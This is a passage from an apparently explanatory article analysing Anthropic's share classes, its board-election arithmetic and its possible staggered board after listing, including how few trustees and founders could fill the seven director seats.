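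Ordinary shareholders can't easily eliminate a class like this by vote. The separate class vote that protects Class N shares from harmful charter changes also protects the Class T share, and because Class T has only one share, its vote amounts to a veto. Before the listing, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock also required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes, according to loops. An important exception is that the founders and employees can override the Trust.

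### How few people can fill Anthropic's seats

Founder LLC's single share is different because it votes with the Class A shares in a general election. But since it always carries 50.1% of the votes, the LLC's members again decide the result. Any four of the seven can direct the share's vote, as Protos points out.

Those four could outvote everyone else, including the other three founders. Each founder has another 1.6% of the total votes through personal shares, according to Financial Express. If four founders back a candidate and everybody else votes for a rival, the founders' candidate gets 56.5% of the votes and the rival gets 43.5%. Other shareholders can't stop the election by staying away, because under Delaware's default rule the Class F share alone is enough for a quorum.

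When all seven founders agree, their candidate gets about 61% of the votes even if every other shareholder votes against. Opposition of 39% at Anthropic's first annual meeting could therefore mean that nobody outside the founding group wanted the director.

The number of people needed to fill the whole board depends partly on how the seventh seat is filled. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, still uses the word "generally" when describing the Trust's authority on its cover, so it leaves open whether the Trust fills four seats alone, or three alone and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent.

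| | Four Trust seats | Three Trust seats and one shared seat |
|---|---|---|
| Seats that three trustees can fill alone | 4 | 3 |
| Seats that four founders can fill alone | 3 | 3 |
| Seats that need the trustees and the committee | 0 | 1 |
| Fewest people who could fill all seven seats | 7 | 7, or more if the committee needs other votes |

On the first count, three trustees and four founders are enough to decide the election. The two groups don't have to agree with each other, because each fills its own seats.

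The same seven people might also be enough on the second count. If Dario and Daniela Amodei made up a majority of the committee and were among the four who directed the Class F share, they could approve the Trust's nominee on their own. If the committee also needed an outside director's vote, the total would be at least eight. With only three trustees in office, both totals would fall by one.

These are the smallest groups that could decide, and in practice the trustees and founders may consult widely and often agree. But anyone trying to influence the board would have to persuade members of these groups. An investor with $10 billion of Class A shares can't elect any director against the founders' wishes, while persuading one undecided trustee or founder might change the outcome for several seats. Publicly disclosing how each trustee and founder voted would make such influence easier to notice.

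At OpenAI, a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, or six people, can fill every seat on the company's board.

### Anthropic's board after the Class F share

The general election will become a real contest only if the founders' special share disappears, which would happen after most of them have left Founder LLC. The board would then split into three groups of similar size, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. That most likely means two groups of two directors and one of three, with one group up for election to a three-year term each year.

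Outside shareholders would still elect only three directors, assuming that the Trust kept its seats. How long they would need to replace all three depends on which groups those seats are in:

- If all three are in the same group, one annual meeting is enough, though shareholders may have to wait up to three years for it.
- If they are in two groups, shareholders need two meetings.
- If there is one in each group, they need three.

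The last arrangement seems the most likely if Anthropic spreads the seats evenly. Suppose it does so and holds its annual meeting every May, and that Founder LLC falls below three members on 1 January 2030. The 90-day wait would end around 1 April 2030, and the 450-day transition would end in late June 2031. Shareholders could then replace one director in May 2032, a second in May 2033 and the third in May 2034, more than four years after Founder LLC fell below three members.

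The counting rule would also start to matter. If Anthropic used plurality voting, an unopposed director would stay for three more years instead of one, even if 60% of voters withheld their support. Majority voting with a firm deadline for losing directors to leave would then be much more useful to shareholders than it is now.

Reuters notes that staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections this century. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found no hostile bidder from 1996 to 2000 that had taken control of a company with an effective staggered board by winning board elections. They counted a staggered board as effective if shareholders couldn't get around it by removing directors early or adding seats.

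A defence against hostile buyers makes sense for Anthropic because it worries about AI falling into the wrong hands. As long as the Trust elects a majority, a buyer can't take over the board by winning the other three seats, even without staggered terms. Staggered terms would matter more if the Trust lost its special share and shareholders elected all seven directors. Shareholders would then need two annual meetings to replace a majority and three to replace everyone.

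Staggered terms could restrain the trustees, who would choose directors for three years while serving only one-year terms themselves. If the four Class T seats were spread across all three groups and the Trust could remove directors only for cause, a new set of trustees would need three annual meetings to replace all the directors they inherited, and a safety dispute could be over long before then.
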